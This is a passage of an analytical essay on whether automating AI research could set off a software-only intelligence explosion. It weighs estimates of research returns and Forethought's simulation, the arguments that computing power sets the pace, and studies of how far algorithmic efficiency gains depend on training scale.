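He started from rough figures for language models. Their software had been improving by about 3.5 times a year, while the hardware available for research grew fourfold and the effective speed of research labour rose 1.6 times. From guesses and some polling, he thought that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. This implies a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. A reader found a mistake in how he combined the figures, and the corrected version is:

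r = 0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

The fraction compares the growth of software with the growth of the inputs that produced it. It is multiplied by 0.6 because only labour would keep growing after a freeze on chips. The result is just below the threshold.

It also assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth the same as doubling the number of researchers. Davidson argued that it is worth about twice as much, because it lets a developer train a smarter model. He based this figure on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Using it raises r to 1.8, and Greenblatt raised his probability to about 60 per cent. The same data can therefore imply that progress fades or explodes, depending on a conversion rate that nobody has measured for AI research.

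### What brings the series to an end

Any task needs some minimum amount of computation, so the 145-day series must eventually stop. No algorithm could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top scientist, for example. At the limit, more research achieves nothing, so r is zero. If r starts at 1.5, it must therefore fall through 1 at some point, after which each doubling takes longer than the last. The formula only describes what happens before then, and Ord compares it to exponential growth, which describes a population well until overcrowding sets in. If the limit is far away, the formula could still hold over many orders of magnitude of improvement.

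Progress may hit a limit on speed before it nears this limit on quality. In the equation, software improves continuously, but in practice a developer has to finish one round of research and training before the next can benefit. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large the gain in each round. If rounds can't be shorter than a week, there can be only 52 in a year. Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as machines replaced people, settle into a fast exponential once rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. A minimum generation time would rule out a literal singularity, but if the minimum were short, years of progress could still fit into months.

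Training is the most obvious obstacle to short rounds, since the final run for a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, the next run could take a third as long and still have ten times the effective compute. Some improvements, such as better instructions to a model or better scaffolding (the code that lets it use tools and work in steps), don't need a new training run. Chan and colleagues consider these workarounds possible but say it is unclear how far they can go.

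### How much room is left

The further the first automated researchers are from the limits of software, the longer r can stay above 1. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limits to be close. Humans were presumably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, which doesn't make them the cleverest possible.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much more efficiently the human brain learns than AI does. It estimates that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, and then matches a human expert for the same running compute, the brain is 10,000 times more efficient as a learner, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Forethought allows for a gap of two to six.

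Forethought then adds the gains a designer might make over the brain, the largest of which comes from data. According to a scaling rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a language model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which Forethought treats as its parameters, but it takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data over 30 years, counting one per second. If the rule applied to brains, a model trained on much more data could match a brain with perhaps 30,000 times less compute. Forethought puts this gain at between 10 and 100,000 times.

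The other items are smaller. People spend only part of their time learning things relevant to their work, and the material they learn from could be much better. Signals travel slowly through the brain, and each synapse adjusts only to its neighbours, while a training algorithm can adjust a whole network at once. Forethought also allows for differences between people, flaws in the learning process that evolution produced, and the slowness of coordinating through language. Multiplied together, the items suggest that software could improve on human learning by 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10 because some items may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives a total possible improvement of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

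The gap between AI and the brain is the more secure part of the estimate, because a working brain proves that more efficient learning is possible. But the count of 10^24 FLOP covers only one lifetime and leaves out the evolutionary search that gave the brain its initial structure. AI researchers might have to repeat some of that search to get the same efficiency. Evolution also shaped the brain's algorithms and hardware together, as Forethought acknowledges, whereas a developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to fit its algorithms to those chips.

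The gains beyond the brain are much more speculative. The estimate for data applies a rule fitted to one kind of artificial network to the brain, which may follow a quite different rule. It also counts only one piece of data per second, although the eyes alone take in far more. A higher count would make the brain's shortage of data look much smaller and shrink the largest item in the sum. There is also little historical support for gains on this scale. Forethought cites an Epoch AI finding that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose a hundredfold in three years, and says that Epoch AI has no examples of much larger gains over any period.

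Even a correct estimate of how far software can improve would not show that researchers could achieve that improvement. A far better learning algorithm may exist, but finding it may require larger experiments than the available chips allow. Forethought concedes that returns might therefore deteriorate long before software reaches its limits. A long explosion requires room for improvement, but that room is only weak evidence that r will start above 1.

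### Forethought's simulation

Forethought used this range in a simulation of how fast and how far an explosion might go. The simulation begins when a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, which raises research labour 900-fold. It assumes that compute stays constant and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. Each run draws four uncertain inputs at random.

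The most important factor is how much faster software progress becomes on the first day. Forethought cites a survey of five researchers who estimated that overall AI progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of recent progress, that mean implies a tenfold speed-up in software. Several other methods gave estimates between 15 and 28. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

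The second input is r, for which it uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, after a chain of adjustments to historical data. The third is the distance to the limits, which it puts at 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates, assuming effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. The last is the effect of extra labour when compute is fixed. The median exponent is 0.3, so doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only about 23 per cent. Because of the equation's form, more labour always helps at least a little, however scarce experiments become.

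At these medians, progress accelerates gently, with each doubling at first taking about 97 per cent as long as the last. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. It therefore drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress then begins to slow. Larger accelerations occur in runs with a high r, a distant limit or both.

Forethought reports its results as years of overall AI progress, which includes the past contribution of growing compute. Because software supplies only half of that progress, three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. The table's middle column gives Forethought's probabilities. The right-hand column is a simple check. It uses Forethought's range for the initial speed-up and shows how often the same result would occur if progress then stayed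 at that speed and had no limit.

| Outcome | Forethought's simulation | Constant speed after automation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | about 60% | about 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 1 year | about 20% | about 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months | about 40% | about 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months | about 10% | 0% |

The 60 per cent result, which Forethought emphasises, is not evidence that progress would keep accelerating. A sixfold initial speed-up that held steady for a year would produce the same three years of progress, and Forethought's range makes such a speed-up about 60 per cent likely. The estimate of the initial speed-up comes largely from asking researchers to imagine a workforce none of them has seen. Acceleration matters much more in the four-month results, because ten years of progress in four months would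 require software to improve at 60 times its recent pace, nearly double the largest initial speed-up in the simulation.

Two variants make little difference to the three-year figure. In the first, the developer spends some of its software gains on shorter training runs, and the results hardly change. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before compute stops growing. The probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 32 per cent in this variant, probably because Forethought also gave it a higher r and a more distant limit.

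AI improved a lot in the three years between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and again in the three years between ChatGPT and o3. Six years of progress at recent rates would increase effective compute a millionfold. Forethought quotes Greenblatt's estimate that this might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers working at 30 times human speed into 30 million much more capable ones working at 120 times human speed.

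Forethought calls the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and does not put much faith in the specific numbers. The simulation assumes that progress follows smooth trends, so it leaves out the possibilities that a new approach to AI makes progress much faster or that current methods stop improving soon after they automate research. Forethought does not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a new approach, because that would take 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, almost twice its highest estimate of what is possible.

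## The case that computing power sets the pace

Forethought's simulation assumes that extra researchers always speed up progress at least a little, even when they share a fixed stock of chips. Critics of the software-only singularity think experiments would soon become the scarce input. In effect, they apply the bitter lesson to research. They argue that researchers find good methods, and learn which ones work, by running large experiments, so the rate of discovery depends mainly on the compute available for testing.

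### Learning by experiment

Researchers have little theory for predicting whether a change to a language model will help. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson gives the intuitive version of the compute bottleneck objection, which he rejects. The argument is that machine learning is empirical, so nobody can know what works without running the experiments.

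DeepMind's 2022 rule for matching a model's size to its training data is a good example of a finding that probably could not have been reached by reasoning alone. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that size and data should grow together, which meant that the leading models of the time were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

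According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, AI developers are limited by compute for experiments rather than by the number of researchers. The article quotes a member of DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. This single guess does not cover how much faster the programme would go with ten times as many researchers.

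### Inputs that grew together

AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom, shows how an old idea may not succeed until hardware improves. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, and it made far fewer errors than its rivals. Its basic design, the convolutional network, dated from the 1980s. By 2012 researchers had more than a million labelled photographs and cheap graphics processors, video-game chips that do many simple calculations at once. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two of these chips. The team added new techniques of its own, but expected further gains simply from faster processors and more data.

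The Transformer also owes much of its success to its fit with the hardware. An LSTM processes a passage one word at a time, and each step depends on the one before, so much of a graphics processor sits idle. A Transformer processes every position at once during training. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, when large numbers of parallel processors were available.

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil draw a general lesson from cases like these. They are former Epoch AI researchers who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in Mechanize, Besiroglu said that many of the big innovations of the previous five years were ways to use compute more effectively. He named the Transformer, DeepMind's scaling rule and FlashAttention, a faster way to run the Transformer's central operation on a graphics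 processor.

FlashAttention fits the argument less well than the other examples. It reduces the amount of data moved between a chip's memory and its processing units, and researchers can test it on a single machine. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would want more discoveries like it. The examples show that hardware determined which ideas were worth having, but not all of them show that finding ideas took more and more compute.

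Growth rates provide broader evidence. Besiroglu says that the efficiency of traditional software has improved by about 30 per cent a year, roughly in line with hardware. AI software followed the same pattern until the deep-learning era, when its progress sped up at about the time developers began increasing their compute much faster. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that experiment compute and AI software efficiency have both recently grown three- to fourfold a year, faster than in the other software fields it compares. Besiroglu adds that new algorithms and architectures tend to come from organisations with many graphics processors, and less often from universities.

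None of this proves that compute caused the software progress. Spending, data and the number of researchers grew over the same years, and the organisations with the most chips could also hire the best people. Software progress may also drive compute growth, since better algorithms make chips more valuable and attract money to buy them. Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that if research needs both good ideas and compute, a shortage of either can hold it back, so a well-run company can beat one that has more chips but wastes them. His reply is sound, but it means that a company's success with less compute can't refute his view.

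Multiplying research effort many times over while holding compute fixed would settle the matter, but nobody has tried it. Besiroglu says that some AI companies run several teams with different amounts of staff and compute, but he knows of no published results. Even published results might not help much, because no company would choose an allocation as lopsided as the one in dispute. The historical record therefore can't be used to predict how software would progress without more compute, including whether it would stall.

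Patel cited a survey by Daniel Kokotajlo in which researchers said that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make about a third of their usual progress. If the Gemini researcher's guess also applied to cuts in compute, they would make only about a tenth. Erdil distrusts such answers because a researcher who loses compute still benefits from discoveries by everyone who keeps theirs. If the whole industry had a thirtieth of the compute, those discoveries would slow down too.

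### Erdil's and Besiroglu's alternative

Besiroglu compares the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities, and none of these would have transformed the economy alone. He and Erdil expect AI to eventually produce explosive economic growth through automation across the whole economy. More output would pay for more chips, power stations and data, which would produce better AI. Erdil thinks the feedback becomes much stronger once hardware grows along with software.

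*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives three reasons to doubt a software-only singularity. First, a researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so it should not be much easier to automate than other remote work. Second, research also needs experiment compute and data, which would become bottlenecks if only cognitive effort grew. Third, many important innovations seem to help only in large training runs, so past rates of software progress may not continue once compute stops growing.

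Erdil calls these arguments "not very strong". He still gives a roughly 10 per cent chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will become ten times faster for at least a few months while compute no more than doubles. Much of his doubt may be about timing, since he gives AI only about a 30 per cent chance of automating all remote work within ten years. If automated AI research is about as likely by then, and the acceleration requires it, his 10 per cent implies roughly a one-in-three chance of acceleration once research is automated. Besiroglu conceded to Patel that if AI reached human level as early as 2027, he would think a software-only singularity quite likely, because getting there with so little compute would mean software had been unusually productive.

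Besiroglu based his later date on compute. He counted about one major new capability for every thousandfold increase in training compute since AlexNet: mastery of complex games, then language, then perhaps abstract reasoning and coding. He thought the economy could support another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase before AI took a sizeable share of world output. At the past rate, that increase would bring about one more major capability, but he thought AI still lacked several, including the ability to pursue goals over long periods.

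The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a major capability. Patel pointed out that developers had turned language models into chatbots and then into reasoning models with a small fraction of the compute used for the original training. Besiroglu answered that these steps seem to need little compute only because years of scaling came first. That may be true, but it also supports the other side, because some of the missing capabilities may now take little compute to add if the compute-intensive foundation already exists.

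### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert puts more weight on how AI companies work. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he says a runaway process needs AI systems that can keep building their successors, gains that grow from one generation to the next, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He names three sources of this friction.

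**The research that AI can automate is too narrow.** AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss on a test set. A lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers get many methods to work together while balancing many goals. Lambert says over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, generated enthusiasm during his PhD but never changed his own job.

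**Adding agents brings diminishing returns.** Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher can gain a lot by running three or four agents at once, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that describes how much time can be saved by dividing up a task. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of workers can make it more than ten times faster. He expects the final limits to be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed for experiments.

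Companies have to divide expensive compute between research and paying customers, and between rival research projects. Lambert considers this a smaller source of friction, but one that better models won't remove. AI currently makes improvements that use less than $1 million of resources a day, and he doubts that companies will let AI systems run experiments costing billions of dollars from start to finish without people involved.

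Lambert nevertheless expects a huge step forward in 2026. AI is automating much of the engineering, which allows more and faster experiments, and it will go on to automate routine research such as choosing a model's settings. He compares this to earlier bursts of progress from larger models and from reasoning, which felt exponential at first and later levelled off. He thinks AI systems will exploit known methods very quickly, but doubts that they will find the next fundamentally new one. He therefore expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

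Much of this friction comes from people. Human supervisors, executives and budget meetings could slow progress over the next few years, but in a software-only singularity AI systems already do all the research, including directing other agents. The remaining friction would come from the similarity of the agents, the difficulty of inventing new methods, and the time and compute that experiments need. Lambert's case is therefore stronger as a forecast of the near future than as an argument that full automation would not speed up progress.

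Lambert's earlier 2025 essay in Interconnects, *State of play of AI progress*, argued that developers were too short of compute to give automated researchers free rein over billions of dollars' worth. Ryan Greenblatt replied that if those researchers made rapid progress, they would save far more compute than they used. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year, depending on the task. If a company gave its automated researchers a fifth of its chips and they doubled the efficiency of everything else it ran, the remaining four fifths would do 1.6 times as much work as all the chips did before.

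Greenblatt's reply explains why a company would pay for the research. That does not guarantee that the research would keep accelerating, because the chips it frees help with discovery only if researchers still learn enough from experiments run on them. Greenblatt also conceded that companies' reluctance to put all their compute into research is some evidence about the returns to research, though those returns could change once AI does the work.

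Lambert proposed that a fall in research's share of compute, relative to the share that serves customers, would support his view. The Tom's Hardware estimate shows that research had a high share of Anthropic's compute in early 2026, but not whether that share is rising or falling.

### Stopping, capping or delaying the acceleration

Most people on both sides agree that experiments would be a constraint. A reader of an Epoch AI newsletter pointed out that *AI 2027* already assumes a shortage of experiment compute, and the newsletter's author agreed that the real question was how much the shortage matters. Critics give three answers, often without distinguishing them.

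One possibility is that a shortage of compute stops the acceleration. Research gets faster for a while, and then additional AI researchers achieve almost nothing because they have no chips to test their ideas on. Epoch AI thinks this could happen before software efficiency has improved tenfold, if labour and compute in AI research are as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital in American manufacturing. That comparison may not be fair. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that better design and selection of experiments might let labour replace some of the compute.

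A weaker claim is that compute limits research to some multiple of its current speed. In a Forethought essay, Davidson calculates that, under one version of the formula economists use, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. A limit that high would still allow enormous changes within a year.

Progress would slow from its capped rate, however, if ideas kept getting harder to find. In Jones's growth equation, research effort would stay at its maximum while further improvement kept getting harder. With β at 1, a 32-fold gain in the software level (five doublings) would cancel a thirtyfold speed-up. If software efficiency had been doubling every six months, the developer would make that gain in about nine months instead of two and a half years, and then be back at roughly its old pace. A cap on research effort therefore leads to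 a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, unless something raises the cap.

Those who think limited compute would only delay the acceleration expect better software to get more out of the same chips. Eth and Davidson of Forethought argue that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for each experiment or training run, so the same chips could run more of them as software improved. Anthropic expects something similar. In company text quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it calls gains in algorithmic efficiency "compute multipliers". Anthropic says that these gains build on one another and that its Claude models will eventually find them unaided, at an increasing rate, though the company has an interest in having this forecast believed. Its *When AI builds itself* is more guarded and makes full self-improvement conditional on "enough compute".

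Whether limited computing power caps progress or only delays it depends on which experiments researchers need. If they can keep learning from runs of a fixed effective size, every efficiency gain lets them run more experiments, and computing power constrains them less as software improves. If results from smaller runs don't carry over to their latest model, they have to test each idea near that model's scale, so the experiments grow with the model and the gain disappears.

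Training time could also slow progress, even for a developer with plenty of chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. He argues that progress therefore depends on how quickly researchers get better at dividing up work and combining the results. If this ability keeps pace with the number of automated researchers, the explosion goes ahead as standard models predict. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower, and if it lags far enough, automation raises the growth rate only once. Trammell does not claim to know which case applies, and says researchers have barely studied the question.

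### Progress that follows chips and power

If compute sets the pace, automating research should speed up progress once, after which the pace depends on how fast developers can add chips and the electricity to run them. In Jones's equation, if research effort can grow only as fast as experiment compute, then in the long run software doubles r times for each doubling of compute. With r at 1.2, the median in Forethought's simulation, and compute growing fourfold a year, software would double about 2.4 times a year. If compute grew by only 20 per cent a year, a doubling would take about three years, however many automated researchers the company had. With no growth in compute, each doubling would take longer than the last.

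In the first months after automation, this pattern might look the same as a software-only singularity, because both begin with a jump. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a model in which full automation yields 3.5 years of progress in the first year with no additional compute, even though r is 0.7 and the process eventually fades.

Erdil's long-range forecast relies heavily on computing power. He expects AI to overtake human work in economic importance at around the time its total computing power exceeds that of all human brains. On his estimates, the data-centre chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 provided about 1/2,500 of that power. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, he expects AI to pass the threshold within 20 years. He admits that nobody knows whether AI will use compute more or less efficiently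 than the brain does, and a large gain in software efficiency would bring the date forward.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that compute, investment, data and energy use will keep growing exponentially until the end of the decade. It lists shortages of chips or power among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. It also includes substantial automation of AI research among the things that could break the trend, so its forecast, though based on growth in compute, allows for software to change the pace.

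## How much algorithms have contributed, and whether their gains depend on scale

Both sides of the argument about computing power rely on the same figure for how fast AI software has been improving. A faster rate raises estimates of r, the returns to research effort, and makes an explosion look more likely. In the simulations behind GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty over whether an explosion happens. But while software was improving, developers were also making training runs several times larger each year. Because some methods help more in large runs, part of the apparent progress in software may have come from the growth of the runs, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips could not count on that part.

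### Progress as a residual

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate how much AI has improved, work out how much of the improvement extra training compute would explain, and credit the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth that extra labour and capital leave unexplained. The usual model is

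capability index = A × T

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Anything that makes models better without adding to T ends up in A, whether or not it is an algorithm.

The simplest way to estimate A is to choose a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. They also cite a 2013 review by Katja Grace of chess and Go programs, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical solver. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, but warned that her figures were probably optimistic because problems where progress is fast attract more attention.

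Estimates for language models are higher and vary much more. The estimates below, which Epoch AI collected, mostly cover pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They largely leave out post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions or to reason.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute needed to predict text equally well, from pre-training alone | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
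| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Compute needed for equal capability, with some gains from post-training | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Aaron Scher, December 2025 | Compute needed to catch up with a level that earlier models had reached | 16 times (median) | 2 to 200 times, around his overall guess of 20 |

Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, picks narrow bands of capability and measures how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach each band falls. Catching up may be easier than leading, since a follower can train its model on the output of a stronger one. But some studies of this kind try to exclude models trained that way and still find very fast progress.

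The method is also unreliable when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

Statistical models make better use of scarce data but need stronger assumptions. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper and wrote the Epoch AI essay, admits that the paper treated all developers as having equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is now about tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold. Threefold growth is 1.6 doublings a year and tenfold is 3.3, so the higher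 estimate would roughly double r if research inputs had grown at the same rate as before.

Ho finds his own estimate, a tenfold efficiency gain each year, hard to reconcile with what developers have visibly changed. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate, the later model's software should be nearly a million times more efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. He thinks better data explains part of the gap, and the rest comes from a few methods whose advantage grew with the size of training runs.

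### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account, one innovation at a time, for the 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 that Ho's 2024 estimate implies. Earlier work usually gave each innovation a single number for the compute it saves, but Gundlach and colleagues let that number vary with the size of the training run.

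They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They swapped individual components of a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding each word's position made training 1.44 times as efficient. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, made it 1.67 times as efficient, and a newer activation function only 1.17 times. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range gave the largest gain, 1.87 times.

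If the separate gains multiplied, a modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with 2017-style parts, but the measured difference was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare replacing one part at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than it did in the Model T, so this method exaggerates what each part contributes.

Together, the changes the researchers tested, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient at this scale. Three other improvements were too hard to test in small models, so the researchers took estimates from other papers: 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word), 3 times for better data, and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain is still only about 76 times, a factor of 290 short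 of the target.

The researchers then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained LSTMs of various sizes up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers up to 29 million, and fitted a scaling law to each architecture. As compute increased, reducible error fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a high level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, which suggests that later refinements added little that grows with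 scale.

The other scale-dependent change was DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues. The waste is small in runs of the size Kaplan's team tested and grows in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues admit that they don't know which advice many developers followed.

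Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total. Their reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. They suggest this gap could come from data, tokenisers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations they did not test.

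The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 figure applies to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Few researchers have tried to find the best settings for large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. In all these variations, most of the gain still comes from the two scale-dependent changes. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large that advantage has become.

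### What a fixed budget does to the historical rate

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last, but invents nothing new. Compared with LSTMs, the models become about 63 per cent more efficient each year, because the Transformer's lead widens as compute grows. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they have a constant twofold advantage, according to Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Measured progress can therefore continue for years after researchers stop finding improvements.

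Most estimates treat algorithmic progress as a function of time, as if discoveries arrived at a steady pace. Over the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the effects of time and compute are hard to separate. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP of training compute, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only about a 20-fold gain, compared with roughly 32-fold from a decade of better hardware under Moore's law.

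In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, research fellow James Tillman makes a similar comparison using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. With the actual growth in training runs, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain would have come from switching to the Transformer, which developers could do only once.

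He also thinks the paper may understate how much depends on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies estimate that the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7 times at 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. These figures are inconsistent, so they are better evidence that the gain grows with compute than of how large it is.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers could then greatly improve algorithms, but the improvements would go largely unused until developers added enough chips. The paper says that earlier work shows "conclusively" that the simple A × T model is wrong. That work relies on small experiments and long extrapolations, which give good reason to doubt the model but don't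 conclusively refute it.

A freeze on chips, however, would hold a leading developer at its current scale rather than send it back to 10^18 FLOP, so the developer could still use every method that helps at its current scale. Tillman therefore argues that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If larger budgets open up new kinds of algorithm, automated researchers held at 10^32 FLOP might still have many discoveries to make that nobody could have used at 10^27. The past rate of algorithmic progress at a small fixed budget would then be a poor guide to the future rate at a large one. This is possible, but it rests on an analogy with brains and organisations that gain new abilities as they grow, and Tillman regards the whole question as uncertain.

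### Separating large-scale from small-scale methods

A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar conclusion using a different method. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how the team reviewed well-documented families of language models and divided their innovations into two groups. Compute-independent methods help in both small and large models. Compute-dependent methods do little in small models, or even harm them, and become useful only with a lot of compute.

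The team then tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, roughly a ninth of the original's size. Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, all compute-independent, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The team classed the Transformer as compute-dependent and took its gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale from the literature. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain in efficiency.

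The team based the division less on its experiments than this suggests. A test at one model size can't show how a gain changes with size, so the team often relied on whether a method appeared in both small and large published models or only in large ones. That is a rough guide, because developers may adopt a method late for reasons unrelated to scale. One of Josephson's main examples, multi-query attention, reduces the memory a model uses but saved no training compute in the team's test. FlashAttention is also awkward to count, because Gundlach and colleagues treat it as saving time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

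Josephson cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress despite limited hardware. American export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and it trained the model in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used about 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. The saving came from algorithms, but Josephson says the most important of them work best at scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is a very large run by academic standards. The case shows that a developer can do a great deal with limited hardware, but not that DeepSeek could have found the same methods with only small experiments.

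Tom Davidson had already questioned whether discovery needs such large runs, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones and that progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can afford the largest training runs. Josephson answered that even a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. Experiments of that size may reveal which methods will work in the final run. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that a frozen developer could still discover scale-dependent methods as long as its mid-sized experiments remained informative.

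### Progress that comes from data

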